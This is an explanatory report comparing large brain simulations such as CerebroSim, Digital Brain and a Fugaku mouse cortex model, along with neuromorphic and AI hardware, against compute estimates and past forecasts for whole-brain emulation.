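CerebroSim's model uses brain scans at a coarse scale. The group divided the brain into small volumes called voxels, with 18,432 in the cortex and 1,536 in the rest of the brain. It assigned neurons in proportion to the grey matter in each voxel, measured by magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), with about 16 billion in the cortex and 70 billion elsewhere. Diffusion imaging, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, supplied the probability that a neuron in one voxel connects to a neuron in another. Within each voxel, the neurons follow a standard statistical circuit. The long-distance connections therefore resemble those of a real brain on average, but individual synapses do not correspond to real ones. The model averages about 1,160 synapses per neuron, near the bottom of the usual range of 1,000 to 10,000.

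The simulation uses leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons, without dendrites. It draws synaptic weights and delays at random from normal distributions and then keeps them fixed. The group left out plasticity because it considered the biological evidence too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain.

CerebroSim's biological testing is also limited. The preprint shows the spikes of 5,638 neurons from four voxels in the area of cortex that handles touch, under normal settings and under settings meant to represent epilepsy. The neurons fire in more irregular clusters under the epilepsy settings. The group describes this difference but does not compare either pattern with recordings from patients, and it acknowledges an "apparent mismatch" between the output of spiking simulations and scans of brain activity. CerebroSim is a brain simulation rather than a minimal brain emulation, which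 would require an accurate connectome.

Because a random number generator chose each neuron's connections, the program can also save memory by discarding them and regenerating them from the same seed (the generator's starting number) whenever the neuron fires. In a test on 144 nodes, a more compact index cut memory use to 65% of the usual amount, and regenerating the synapses cut it to 21.8%, with little effect on the running time.

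The group does not state whether the 86-billion-neuron run used regeneration, but it may not have needed to. The whole model only just fitted on 4,608 nodes, which have about 2.65 petabytes of memory, or 26 bytes per synapse, and a synapse's target, weight and delay can fit in about ten bytes. An emulation could not use regeneration, because wiring measured from a real brain has no random seed from which to reproduce it. Weights altered by learning would also have to be stored.

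### Earlier simulations

The table compares CerebroSim with other large runs. A dash marks a figure missing from the descriptions of the run. Each share of peak is the sustained speed divided by the 64-bit peak of the nodes used.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Share of peak | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "cat-scale" cortex, 2009 | 1.6 billion | about 9 trillion | Points | – | 643 for each hertz of firing |
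| IBM, Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Points, on a simulated chip design | – | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Points | – | 2,482 |
| Cerebellum, K computer, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Integrate-and-fire points | – | 578 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire points, four receptor types | – | 65–118.8 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | 1.5% | up to 32 |
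| CerebroSim, LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire points | 1.1% | – |

IBM's 2009 simulation used 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory, and it ran more slowly when the neurons fired more often. One second of activity took 643 seconds to compute at an average of one spike per second, and almost an hour at five spikes per second. These figures come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a preprint on a later simulation. It also gives the number of synapses as 0.887 trillion, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. IBM's own paper, "The cat is out of the bag", as cited in *CORTEX* (2024), refers to 10^13 synapses, which is much closer to 8.87 trillion.

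IBM presented the model as exceeding the scale of a cat's cortex. That November, Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail, called the announcement a hoax in an open letter to the company. He objected that the model's neurons were points with no branches and no detailed ion channels. Markram was promoting a competing approach, and the run did show that a computer could hold and update that many connected units. But his criticism of the label was sound, because the model matched a cat's cortex in its number of parts and not in its wiring or behaviour. Calling a simulation "human-scale" likewise describes its number of parts.

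A neuron count means little by itself. In 2012, IBM used the American supercomputer Sequoia to simulate 530 billion neurons, about six times as many as a human brain has. But the simulated neurons followed the design of a low-power chip that IBM was developing and had only about 260 synapses each, and IBM said it had not built a realistic simulation of a human brain.

The 2013 run on Japan's K computer had far fewer neurons but about 6,000 synapses per neuron. It used all 82,944 nodes and took 41 minutes to simulate one second. Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues later used the same number of K nodes to model the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons but only about 80 synapses per neuron. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team tested the model on a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The firing rates of its Purkinje cells varied between 50 and 80 spikes per second, within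 the range recorded in animals. RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operated K and now operates Fugaku, also describes a simulation of 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses that spans the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum and reproduces some of the brain's resting rhythms. RIKEN calls this the world's first human-scale simulation, although the model has only about half the neurons of a human brain.

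### A human-scale model on graphics processors

The Digital Brain, by Wenlian Lu and colleagues, is the fastest human-scale simulation with a published slowdown. It ran on 14,012 GPUs with 16 gigabytes of memory each. As in CerebroSim, brain scans determined the number of neurons in each voxel and the chance of a connection between voxels. The neurons are also integrate-and-fire points, but each synapse acts through one of four receptor types, each with its own time course.

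Zanichelli and colleagues report slowdowns between 65 and 118.8 at average firing rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second. If the lowest slowdown belongs to the lowest rate, then four times as many spikes less than doubled the slowdown. A straight line through the two extremes would imply that, at 7 spikes per second, about three quarters of the computing time goes to work that doesn't depend on spikes, such as updating neurons at every time step. IBM's 2009 simulation, which had one fiftieth as many neurons, would have had a slowdown of about 4,500 at 7 spikes per second.

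Lu's group also compared the model with real human brain activity, which is unusual at this scale. They estimated general settings on a smaller network of 0.2 billion neurons, then adjusted the full model until its simulated blood-oxygen signal resembled brain scans of people judging pictures. The correlation was above 0.98 in the regions that received the input and 0.75 across the cortex. These correlations are weaker evidence of emulation than they seem, because the group had tuned the model to fit this kind of data. A brain scan also averages over many neurons and several seconds, so very different patterns of spikes can produce the same signal.

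The Digital Brain also saves memory by not storing information about individual synapses, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). The GPUs had 224 terabytes of memory in total, less than five bytes for each of the model's 47.8 trillion synapses, which would have left little room for this information.

Golosio and colleagues developed a version of NEST, a widely used simulator, that runs on many GPUs and stores every connection. They tested it on a model of 32 visual areas in a macaque's cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. On 32 GPUs, the simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time. They calculate that JUPITER, a European exascale machine, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. To make such estimates, they have a few processes each construct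 their share of a huge network without building the rest. No spikes travel in these tests, so the projection covers building and storing the network but not how fast it would run.

### A detailed mouse cortex

The Fugaku simulation took the opposite approach and used its computing power for detail. Yamazaki and Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, an American research organisation, led the project, and the team presented it at a supercomputing conference in November 2025. According to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025), the model covers 86 connected regions of the mouse cortex. Arkhipov told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of interacting compartments, and that simulating one second of activity took no more than 32 seconds.

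*CerebroSim* reports an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s for the Fugaku run on 145,728 nodes, which is 1.5% of those nodes' combined 64-bit peak of about 490 petaflop/s. Much of the arithmetic has to follow the branches of each cell, and every cell type has a different shape, so the work does not form the regular blocks of numbers on which processors reach their peak. This keeps the share low even though the equations for compartments involve more arithmetic than those for point neurons.

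The computing power a simulation needs depends heavily on its neuron model. This run and the macaque simulation had nearly the same number of synapses and ran at broadly similar speeds, but the macaque simulation needed 32 GPUs, while this one needed most of Fugaku, formerly the world's fastest supercomputer. If the reported sustained speed and slowdown come from the same Fugaku run, simulating one second took up to 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or 2.6 × 10^10 per neuron. That is roughly a million times the arithmetic needed for a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron.

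The model does not copy the cortex of any particular mouse, although the university called it a "virtual copy" of a mouse cortex in its announcement. The Allen Institute built it from databases of cell types and connections, and nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex. Yamazaki described the work as a technical feat and "only the first step".

### Chips that keep synapses close to the arithmetic

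Neuromorphic computers, which are based partly on ideas from the nervous system, store synapse data beside the circuits that use it. Many also compute mainly when a spike arrives and have networks built for very short messages. These features remove much of the waiting that holds conventional machines to about 1% of peak. Many neuromorphic chips do not use floating-point arithmetic, so slowdown and energy use are better measures for them than percentage of peak FLOP/s, which is often meaningless.

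Neuromorphic systems still have modest capacity. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, or only about 110 synapses per neuron. Holding 100 trillion synapses would take nearly 800 Hala Points, not counting the connections between systems.

Specialised circuits also restrict what a modeller can simulate. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, based on a standard test model. The model represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, or 3,880 per neuron.

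- SpiNNaker, a British machine made of many small processors, was designed for time steps of 1 millisecond. It first ran the test model 20 times slower than real time, because the model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Researchers later reached real time by redistributing the synaptic work in a way specific to this model.
- IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi chips limit the precision of the weights, the range of delays and the behaviour of the neurons.
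- BrainScaleS-2, which represents neurons with analogue circuits, has 131,072 synapses per chip. The test model would need more than 2,000 chips.

Schöfmann and colleagues wanted similar speed without these restrictions. In October 2026, they reported results on the Graphcore IPU, a commercial chip designed for machine learning. Each IPU has 1,472 cores, each with its own 624 kibibytes (about 640,000 bytes) of fast memory, which the core can read equally quickly in any order. Scattered data, the main obstacle on LineShine, therefore caused much less delay.

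Their program divides the cores into a grid. Each core stores the synapses from one group of source neurons, set by its row, to one group of target neurons, set by its column. In each time step, the cores update their neurons and collect the spikes of each row into a short list. Every core receives only the list for its own row, so it doesn't have to search through spikes from the whole network. It looks up the matching synapses in its local memory and adds their weights to the inputs of the target neurons. The cores in each column then sum their partial results.

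On four IPUs, the test model ran 22.7 times faster than real time, so a day of brain activity would take about an hour to simulate. The previous record was about 20 times real time, on 35 boards with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. Changing the neuron model may require redesigning the FPGA circuits, whereas the IPU version recompiles in a few seconds. The group compared the IPU simulation's firing rates, spike timing and correlations with those from NEST and found close agreement, even with weights stored at 16 bits.

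The simulation reached this speed without keeping the arithmetic units busy. The four chips delivered about 2.2 × 10^10 spikes to synapses per second, while their 5,888 cores ran through about 1.1 × 10^13 clock cycles, or 500 per delivery. Uneven loads are one cause. The group calculated that an average thread handled 2.7 active synapses in a time step while the busiest handled about 18. All the other threads had to wait for the busiest one, but the simulation was still fast because each wait was short.

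The method also slows down when it runs on more chips. On eight IPUs instead of four, the best speed fell to 15.6 times real time because spikes had further to travel. At 22.7 times real time, each 0.1-millisecond step of simulated time must finish in 4.4 microseconds. A single hop across LineShine's network takes 1.07 microseconds, so a message that needed four hops would use almost the whole step, leaving little time for computing. In a whole brain, signals between distant regions have longer delays, which would relax this limit for them, but delays between neighbouring neurons would still be short.

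Memory sets a tighter limit. An IPU holds about 0.9 gigabytes, and the test model needed at least four IPUs. At the same density, 100 trillion synapses would need about 1.3 million. Even the next larger standard models of cortex, with at least ten times as many neurons, are hard to fit if the program must store every synapse. On-chip memory therefore suits long simulations of small circuits, such as one that rewires itself over days, but not yet a human-scale model.

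### Energy

During HPL, LineShine draws about two million times as much power as the brain's 20 watts. The CerebroSim preprint gives no power figure, but at the same power per node as in HPL, its 18,432 nodes would have drawn about 34 megawatts and consumed around 28 megawatt-hours in 2,900 seconds of computing. That much energy could run a human brain for about 160 years. The real consumption was probably lower, because idle arithmetic units use less power than busy ones. The energy used per second of simulated brain activity can't be calculated without knowing how much time was simulated.

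Comparisons between smaller systems are more exact, because many groups have run the same test model. They usually report the energy used per synaptic event, which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. The table shows results that Schöfmann and colleagues collected. A slowdown below 1 means the simulation ran faster than real time, and a nanojoule is 10^-9 joules.

| Hardware | Year | Slowdown | Nanojoules per synaptic event |
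|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2019 | 1.00 | 601 |
| Conventional processors, two nodes | 2022 | 0.53 | 480 |
| One graphics processor | 2023 | 0.27 | 74 |
| 35 FPGA boards | 2023 | 0.05 | 48 |
| One FPGA | 2024 | 0.79 | 9–21 |
| Four Graphcore IPUs | 2026 | 0.044 | 13 |

The figures in the table do not all cover the same components. The one for the IPUs covers only the chips, while the one for the 35 FPGA boards includes external memory and other components, so the real difference between them is smaller than it appears in the table. The lowest figure for the single FPGA is an estimate for the chip's programmable circuits alone. The overall improvement is still large. A 2018 test on conventional processors used 9,940 nanojoules per event, more than 700 times as much as the IPUs. SpiNNaker's place in the table shows that a neuromorphic design does not guarantee low energy use. Its chips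 were made with an older manufacturing process, and newer general-purpose hardware uses less energy per event.

The brain runs on 20 watts and handles 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. Even if all its energy went to them, each arrival would use only 0.00002 to 0.002 nanojoules. The IPUs therefore used roughly 7,000 to 700,000 times as much energy per event as the brain does.

If a human-scale machine could match the IPUs' 13 nanojoules per event, running such a model in real time would take 0.13 to 13 megawatts. An ordinary data centre could supply the lower figure, and LineShine already uses more than the upper one. But the estimate assumes that energy per event stays the same as the model grows, and sending spikes across a building takes more energy than sending them across a chip. The estimate also covers only point neurons with fixed synapses. The Fugaku run needed around a million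 times as much arithmetic per neuron, so a detailed emulation could need far more power.

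## Have existing machines reached the estimated requirement?

The fastest machines have passed the lower estimates but remain far below the highest. Whether they have reached the estimates in between depends on which speed is used for the comparison, peak or sustained.

### Four estimates and six speeds

The lowest estimate in the table below, 10^15 FLOP/s, is Carlsmith's midpoint for matching the brain's abilities. It is also roughly what a model of spiking neurons might need if it updates synapses only when spikes arrive. The other three estimates come from the roadmap: 10^18 for a model of spiking neurons that updates every synapse at every step, 10^22 for one that uses electrical compartments, and 10^25 for one that includes the cell's chemistry.

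Four of the speeds are for LineShine: its 64-bit peak, its HPL and HPCG results from TOP500, and the 24.4 petaflop/s that *CerebroSim* reports for a human-scale brain simulation.

The other two speeds are 16-bit peaks, calculated from figures published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, which its *Methodology* defines as 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, the peak of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Its *AI data centers updates* lists a Meta site with 58,300 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips and a total capacity of 147,000 H100 equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip. A B300 therefore peaks at about 5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits. These chips run half as fast at 16 bits, so the B300's 16-bit peak is about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

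The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts its capacity at 1.475 million H100 equivalents, which is 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second at 8 bits and about 1.46 × 10^21 at 16 bits.

In the table, "over" means the speed exceeds the estimate by the factor given, and "short" means it falls below the estimate by that factor.

| Estimate (FLOP/s) | LineShine, peak | LineShine, HPL | LineShine, HPCG | LineShine, CerebroSim | One B300, 16-bit peak | Colossus 2, 16-bit peak |
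|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 2,700× over | 2,200× over | 22× over | 24× over | 2.5× over | 1.5 million× over |
| 10^18 | 2.7× over | 2.2× over | 45× short | 41× short | 400× short | 1,500× over |
| 10^22 | 3,700× short | 4,500× short | 450,000× short | 410,000× short | 4 million× short | 6.9× short |
| 10^25 | 3.7 million× short | 4.5 million× short | 450 million× short | 410 million× short | 4 billion× short | 6,900× short |

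All the speeds exceed 10^15 but not 10^22. The choice of speed matters most in the 10^18 row, which is the estimate for a spiking brain model. LineShine exceeds this requirement by its peak speed or its HPL result, but its HPCG result is 45 times too low. People may therefore disagree about whether computers have reached this level even when they are referring to the same machine.

HPCG is a better guide than HPL to how fast a machine would run a brain simulation, because memory traffic limits both HPCG and brain simulations. The peak and HPL columns are more relevant to Carlsmith's estimate, since an AI system that matched the brain's abilities without simulating it might do mostly dense arithmetic.

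### Matching the operation count to the program

The 24.4 petaflop/s in the CerebroSim column can't be used with the 10^18 estimate to calculate a running time, because the two figures describe different programs. The 10^18 figure is for a program that updates 10^15 synapses a thousand times a second. CerebroSim updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it, so it skips most of those operations. Dividing 10^18 by 24.4 petaflop/s gives 41, but that doesn't mean LineShine simulates a human-scale spiking network 41 times slower than real time.

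A rough calculation for LineShine shows how much the two kinds of program can differ. Suppose a model has 10^15 synapses, each with four bytes of state that change at every step. The states take up 4 petabytes. LineShine's fast memory holds 1.45 petabytes, so the other 2.55 must be stored in slower memory, which can deliver about 11 petabytes per second across the whole machine. Reading those 2.55 petabytes once takes 0.23 seconds. If one simulated second takes a thousand steps, the model runs at least 230 times slower than real time, even if the arithmetic takes no time.

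If the program acts only on spikes and each synapse receives one per second, the slowdown from synapses alone falls from a factor of 230 to about 6. Each arrival needs eight bytes, and in the worst case the memory has to deliver a separate 64-byte unit to supply them. A second of brain activity then requires 6.4 × 10^16 bytes, which take about six seconds to read from the slower memory. Updating the neurons and sending spikes across the network would add to this time.

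The first program sustains about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s at one operation per update. The second sustains only about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s at two operations per arrival, but it finishes almost 40 times sooner.

A valid comparison therefore uses the same program for both the number of operations needed to simulate each second of brain activity and the number sustained per second. For CerebroSim, only the sustained rate is public. A measured slowdown relative to real time makes the operation count unnecessary. The lowest published slowdown for a human-scale model is 65, meaning that each second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate. By this measure, no existing machine has run a model with as many neurons as a human brain in real time, even with simple point neurons.

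### Memory

An emulation also needs enough memory. The roadmap's spiking model needs 8,000 terabytes and its compartment model needs 10,000. LineShine has about 13,000 terabytes if one counts both kinds of memory, so it could hold either model. The chemical model needs a million terabytes, 77 times as much as LineShine has.

For an AI chip, memory changes the answer much more. Nvidia gives the B300 288 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. The number of B300s needed for the roadmap's spiking model then depends on what one counts:

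- To reach 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit peak takes 400 chips.
- To hold 8,000 terabytes takes about 28,000.
- To fetch four bytes for each of 10^18 operations every second takes 500,000.

The first number corresponds to a few racks of equipment and the last to most of Colossus 2, which probably has around 600,000 chips. The data centre's peak performance is 1,500 times the estimate, but its memory bandwidth would be barely enough to run this model in real time, even without counting communication between chips.

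A single chip may also have too little memory to match a brain. One B300 exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s, but storing 10^14 synaptic weights at one byte each takes 100 terabytes, the memory of about 350 such chips. Software that matched the brain's abilities without copying its synapses might need much less. Nobody knows how much less, and Carlsmith's estimate covers only processing.

### Number format

The 16-bit peak of Colossus 2 is about 530 times LineShine's 64-bit peak, but only about 130 times its 16-bit peak.

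At 64 bits, LineShine could have a higher peak than Colossus 2. Nvidia designed the B300 for AI, and each chip peaks at only a little over 1 teraflop/s at 64 bits. If Colossus 2 consisted entirely of B300s, it would have about 580,000 of them and a combined 64-bit peak of roughly 0.7 exaflop/s, about a quarter of LineShine's. The real figure is higher, because the site also uses the older B200, which is much faster at 64 bits.

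Lower-precision numbers seem adequate for point neurons, at least in the small cortical circuit that Schöfmann and colleagues simulated with 16-bit weights. Nobody has shown the same for a brain-sized model with thousands of compartments per neuron, the kind that would need 10^22 FLOP/s, so the factor of 6.9 in the table is a best case. Using Epoch AI's own 8-bit measure would halve it to 3.4, but the accuracy of the results would be even less certain.

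### Slowdown

Each "short" factor in the table is also how many times slower than real time the model would run, if the program sustains the speed in that column. At its HPL speed, LineShine would take 76 minutes to compute one second of the compartment model. At its HPCG speed, it would take more than five days for each second of that model and over 14 years for each second of the chemical model.

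Whether a machine that runs slower than real time meets the requirement depends on the purpose. *Digital Twin Brain* describes an IBM simulation of 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses that ran 388 times slower than real time, with each neuron firing about eight times a second. At that speed, a researcher could simulate a half-second response to a picture in a little over three minutes. Simulating one day would take more than a year, which is too slow for studying how a brain learns a language.

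### Whether a data centre can act as one machine

LineShine ran HPL as a single program on the whole machine. The figure for Colossus 2 is a sum of chip specifications, and no public benchmark shows the site's performance with all its chips working on one problem.

Epoch AI counts buildings as one data centre if they stand near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, and share an owner or operator. It adds that these buildings "may or may not be networked together." In August 2026, Epoch AI listed three users of Colossus 2: Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI. The total therefore does not show how many chips any one of them could use for a single job.

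The total is an estimate. Where Epoch AI lacks a chip count, it estimates a site's electrical power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then infers how many chips that power could supply. Its analysis suggests about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size would not change any conclusion in the table, since even the smallest shortfall, for the 10^22 requirement, is a factor of 6.9.

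Distance alone would not prevent a brain simulation from spanning several buildings. A signal takes about 50 microseconds to travel 10 kilometres through optical fibre, while axonal delays between distant brain regions last several milliseconds. If the modeller put those regions in different buildings, spikes could arrive in time even in a real-time simulation. Bandwidth is a more serious concern, because engineers can plan the exchanges in AI training as large, regular transfers but cannot plan spikes that way. No one has tried a brain model on anything like half a million AI chips.

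### Predicted dates and what happened

Several authors used their estimates to predict when a machine would have enough computing power to emulate a human brain. They assumed different budgets and measures of performance, so a predicted date can be right for one machine but not for another.

| Forecast | Speed | Predicted date | Budget | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second | 2020s | A cheap computer | Reached at 32-bit peak in 2025 by a $1,999 graphics card |
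| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | About 2010 | A supercomputer | Reached at 64-bit peak in 2012 and on HPL in 2013 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 calculations per second | About 2020 | $1,000 | Not reached |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 2019 | $1 million | Reached on HPL in 2022, at hundreds of times the budget |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^22 FLOP/s | 2033 | $1 million | Not yet due |
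| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^25 FLOP/s | 2044 | $1 million | Not yet due |

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second) equals 10^14 instructions per second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, has a 32-bit peak of about 105 teraflop/s, or 1.05 × 10^14 floating-point operations per second. An instruction is not the same as a floating-point operation, but his forecast was about right if one treats them as equivalent and accepts the card's price.

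Kurzweil's supercomputer date was two or three years too early. The American machine Sequoia had a peak of 20 petaflop/s in 2012, and China's Tianhe-2 sustained 34 petaflop/s on HPL a year later. His date for a $1,000 machine, 2020, was much further off. The RTX 5090 came out five years after that at twice the price, and its 32-bit performance is still about 190 times lower than the required 2 × 10^16 operations per second. The gap is smaller for 16-bit operations, but it remains. Moravec succeeded where Kurzweil failed mainly because Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was 200 times lower, so the two outcomes are weak evidence of who understood the hardware trend better.

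Sandberg and Bostrom labelled their dates as the earliest years in which a $1 million machine would reach each speed, but the dates look like a projection of the world's fastest machines, whatever their price. They gave 2008 for 10^15 FLOP/s. The American supercomputer Roadrunner first passed that speed on HPL that year, and it cost around $100 million.

On that reading, the 2019 date was three years too early as measured by HPL. The first certified exascale system, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, appeared on the June 2022 TOP500 list, according to insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). It cost about $600 million. The date was a year too late as measured by 16-bit peak, because Oak Ridge's Summit had some 27,600 V100 chips in 2018, with a combined peak above 3 exaflop/s. No machine has come close to 10^18 flop/s on HPCG.

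Read literally, with its $1 million budget, the forecast has still not come true. In August, Epoch AI put the cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion for 1.112 million H100 equivalents, including the buildings and cooling. At about $32,000 each, $1 million buys 31 H100 equivalents. Their combined 16-bit peak, the most favourable measure, is 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is a thirtieth of the target seven years after the predicted date.

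### Prospects for 10^22 and 10^25

The roadmap's dates depend on speed growing 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2033, or doubling about once a year. The HPL record has grown much more slowly, taking four years to double from Frontier's first result of 1.1 exaflop/s in 2022 to LineShine's 2.2 in 2026. At that pace, it would not reach 10^22 flop/s until the 2070s. According to Tom's Hardware, the 500 listed machines together sustain 19.57 exaflop/s on HPL, which is about 500 times less than 10^22 flop/s.

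The list is now a poor guide to the largest computers, however. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026) counted only 27 new systems, the fewest it had ever recorded. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* quotes the organisation's explanation that growth has shifted to "AI factories", huge clusters that technology companies run for their own commercial work. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Their demand has also made memory and other components harder for everyone else to buy.

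AI data centres have grown far faster than the HPL record. Since August 2024, the capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the largest would pass 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit peak around the middle of 2028. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used earlier data, projected more cautiously that the leading system would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s in 2030. That system would use two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts.

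On this measure, a machine may meet the requirement before the roadmap's date of 2033, though it would cost far more than $1 million. HPL performance looks likely to reach that level much later than 2033. A compartment model of the brain is unlikely to use AI hardware at anything near its 16-bit peak, so passing 10^22 in 2028 or 2030 would not mean that anyone could run such a model in real time.

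The same doubling rate would take the largest data centre to 10^25 around 2034, but the power required makes this implausible. At the efficiency projected for 2030, a machine with that peak would need about 4,500 gigawatts, more than the roughly 3,500 gigawatts of electricity the whole world generates on average. Chips would have to become hundreds of times more efficient before anyone could power such a machine.

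### Sandberg's 2014 model

A single predicted date doesn't show how uncertain its inputs are, so Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, drew the inputs at random 100,000 times and recorded when emulation first became possible in each case. He counted emulation as possible once there was enough computing power for the necessary level of detail, a project that could afford it, a way to scan a human brain at that level, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

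He chose the inputs as follows.

- The level of detail centres on electrical models of neurons, the range that the 2007 workshop favoured, with a spread of about one level either way.
- The hardware budget lies between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
- Computing power per dollar follows an S-shaped curve fitted to random samples of historical data, so growth eventually levels off.
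- Serious work on scanning starts at some point within 30 years and takes about ten years, give or take ten.
- The neuroscience starts at the same time but takes a much less predictable period, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when hardware, scanning and neuroscience are all ready. Hardware counts as ready when it can run one emulation in real time, so a project that accepts a slower emulation could succeed earlier.

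In the cases where emulation was achieved, it came before 2040 in only 2.4%, before 2053 in a quarter, before 2064 in half and before 2080 in three quarters. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all the cases, hardware never became good enough.

These shares depend heavily on the hardware data. Sandberg repeated the exercise with an older dataset compiled by the economist William Nordhaus. The median date moved only five years, to 2059, but hardware was the last requirement met in 32% of cases and neuroscience in 51%. The share of cases where hardware never sufficed rose from 20% to 51%. The model therefore gives little reason to call either hardware or neuroscience the main obstacle.

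Sandberg wrote that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS (million instructions per second), which he described as roughly the level of proteins. That equals 10^33 instructions per second, but the roadmap gave 10^26 FLOP/s for proteins. The mismatch may be only a slip in the text. But if the roadmap's figures were entered into the model as MIPS, the hardware requirement was a million times too high and the model's predicted hardware dates are much too late.

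Sandberg also calculated how many emulations $1 million would run when the first one succeeds. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, $1 million would run at most one, because the project can only just afford a single emulation. That success would follow years of warning, as researchers emulated smaller animals and waited for faster machines. If neuroscience is the last requirement, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, so $1 million could run thousands of emulations or, in extreme cases, billions, and the first success could come suddenly.

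One of Sandberg's assumptions, a maximum budget of $1 billion, already looks dated, since Epoch AI's cost estimates imply that Colossus 2 has cost about $47 billion. Companies spend this much on AI because they expect to sell the results, and no brain emulation project has comparable funding, but the world is willing to spend much more on computing than the model allowed. Sandberg advised taking the predictions "with a great deal of salt" and described the inputs as his own guesses.

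### Igarashi's projections

Jun Igarashi (2025), in *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends in related fields*, extrapolated measured trends in supercomputing and in classifying cell types, mapping neural connections and recording many neurons at once. He estimated that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be feasible around 2034 and one of a marmoset, a small monkey, around 2044. He expected a human one later than that.

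CerebroSim reached 86 billion neurons the year after Igarashi published his forecast. This does not refute the forecast, because CerebroSim's individual connections were generated from statistics and Igarashi was also predicting when biological data would be available. The mouse brain is a more informative case. LineShine has ample memory for a fairly simple mouse-brain model, and even its HPCG speed exceeds the 5 to 10 petaflop/s that Zanichelli and colleagues estimate such a model needs. At that level of detail, a date of 2034 would reflect the time needed to measure a mouse brain more than to build a faster computer.

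## Why has sufficient hardware not produced emulations of small brains?

If computing power were the main obstacle to emulation, researchers should already have emulated the smallest brains. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Even a highly detailed model of the worm would need little computing power. With 10,000 Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron, the number used in the roadmap for human neurons, the model would need 302 × 10,000 × 1.2 million operations per second, or about 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A $1,999 gaming card has a peak about 30 times higher. If it sustained only 1% of that peak, it would still simulate one second of the worm's neural activity in less than four seconds.

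Researchers have not accepted any worm model as a faithful emulation. In a 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk, a researcher working on the problem wrote that attempts had failed for more than 25 years.

### Three parts of the software

The software of an emulation has three parts:

- Simulator code is the general program that stores the state of each neuron, delivers signals and advances the clock. NEURON, NEST and Brian2 are widely used examples, and the same program can run a worm, a fly or an invented network.
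- Equations describe how a neuron or synapse responds to its inputs. Many sets are available, from integrate-and-fire to Hodgkin–Huxley, although researchers disagree about how much detail is necessary.
- Measured data about one brain include which neurons connect, whether each synapse excites or inhibits, how strong it is, and how each neuron's membrane behaves.

Sandberg and Bostrom use a rule, f, to update the brain's state. The equations give f its general form, the data set the numbers in it, and the simulator computes it. Anyone can reuse the code and equations for another animal, but the data must come from the brain being emulated, or at least from very similar brains.

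### Attempts on the worm

John White and colleagues at Cambridge spent 15 years making the 1986 map, tracing neurons through printed electron microscope images with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical contacts between neurons and 2,000 junctions with muscles. The images came from five animals, including a larva and a male, so the map does not describe any single worm. This may matter, because Zanichelli and colleagues cite later comparisons in which as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections differed between worms of the same age and sex.

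The map also lacks most of the numbers a model needs. Electron microscopes work only on dead, sliced tissue. They show where a synapse is, but they do not measure its strength and give little evidence of whether it excites or inhibits.

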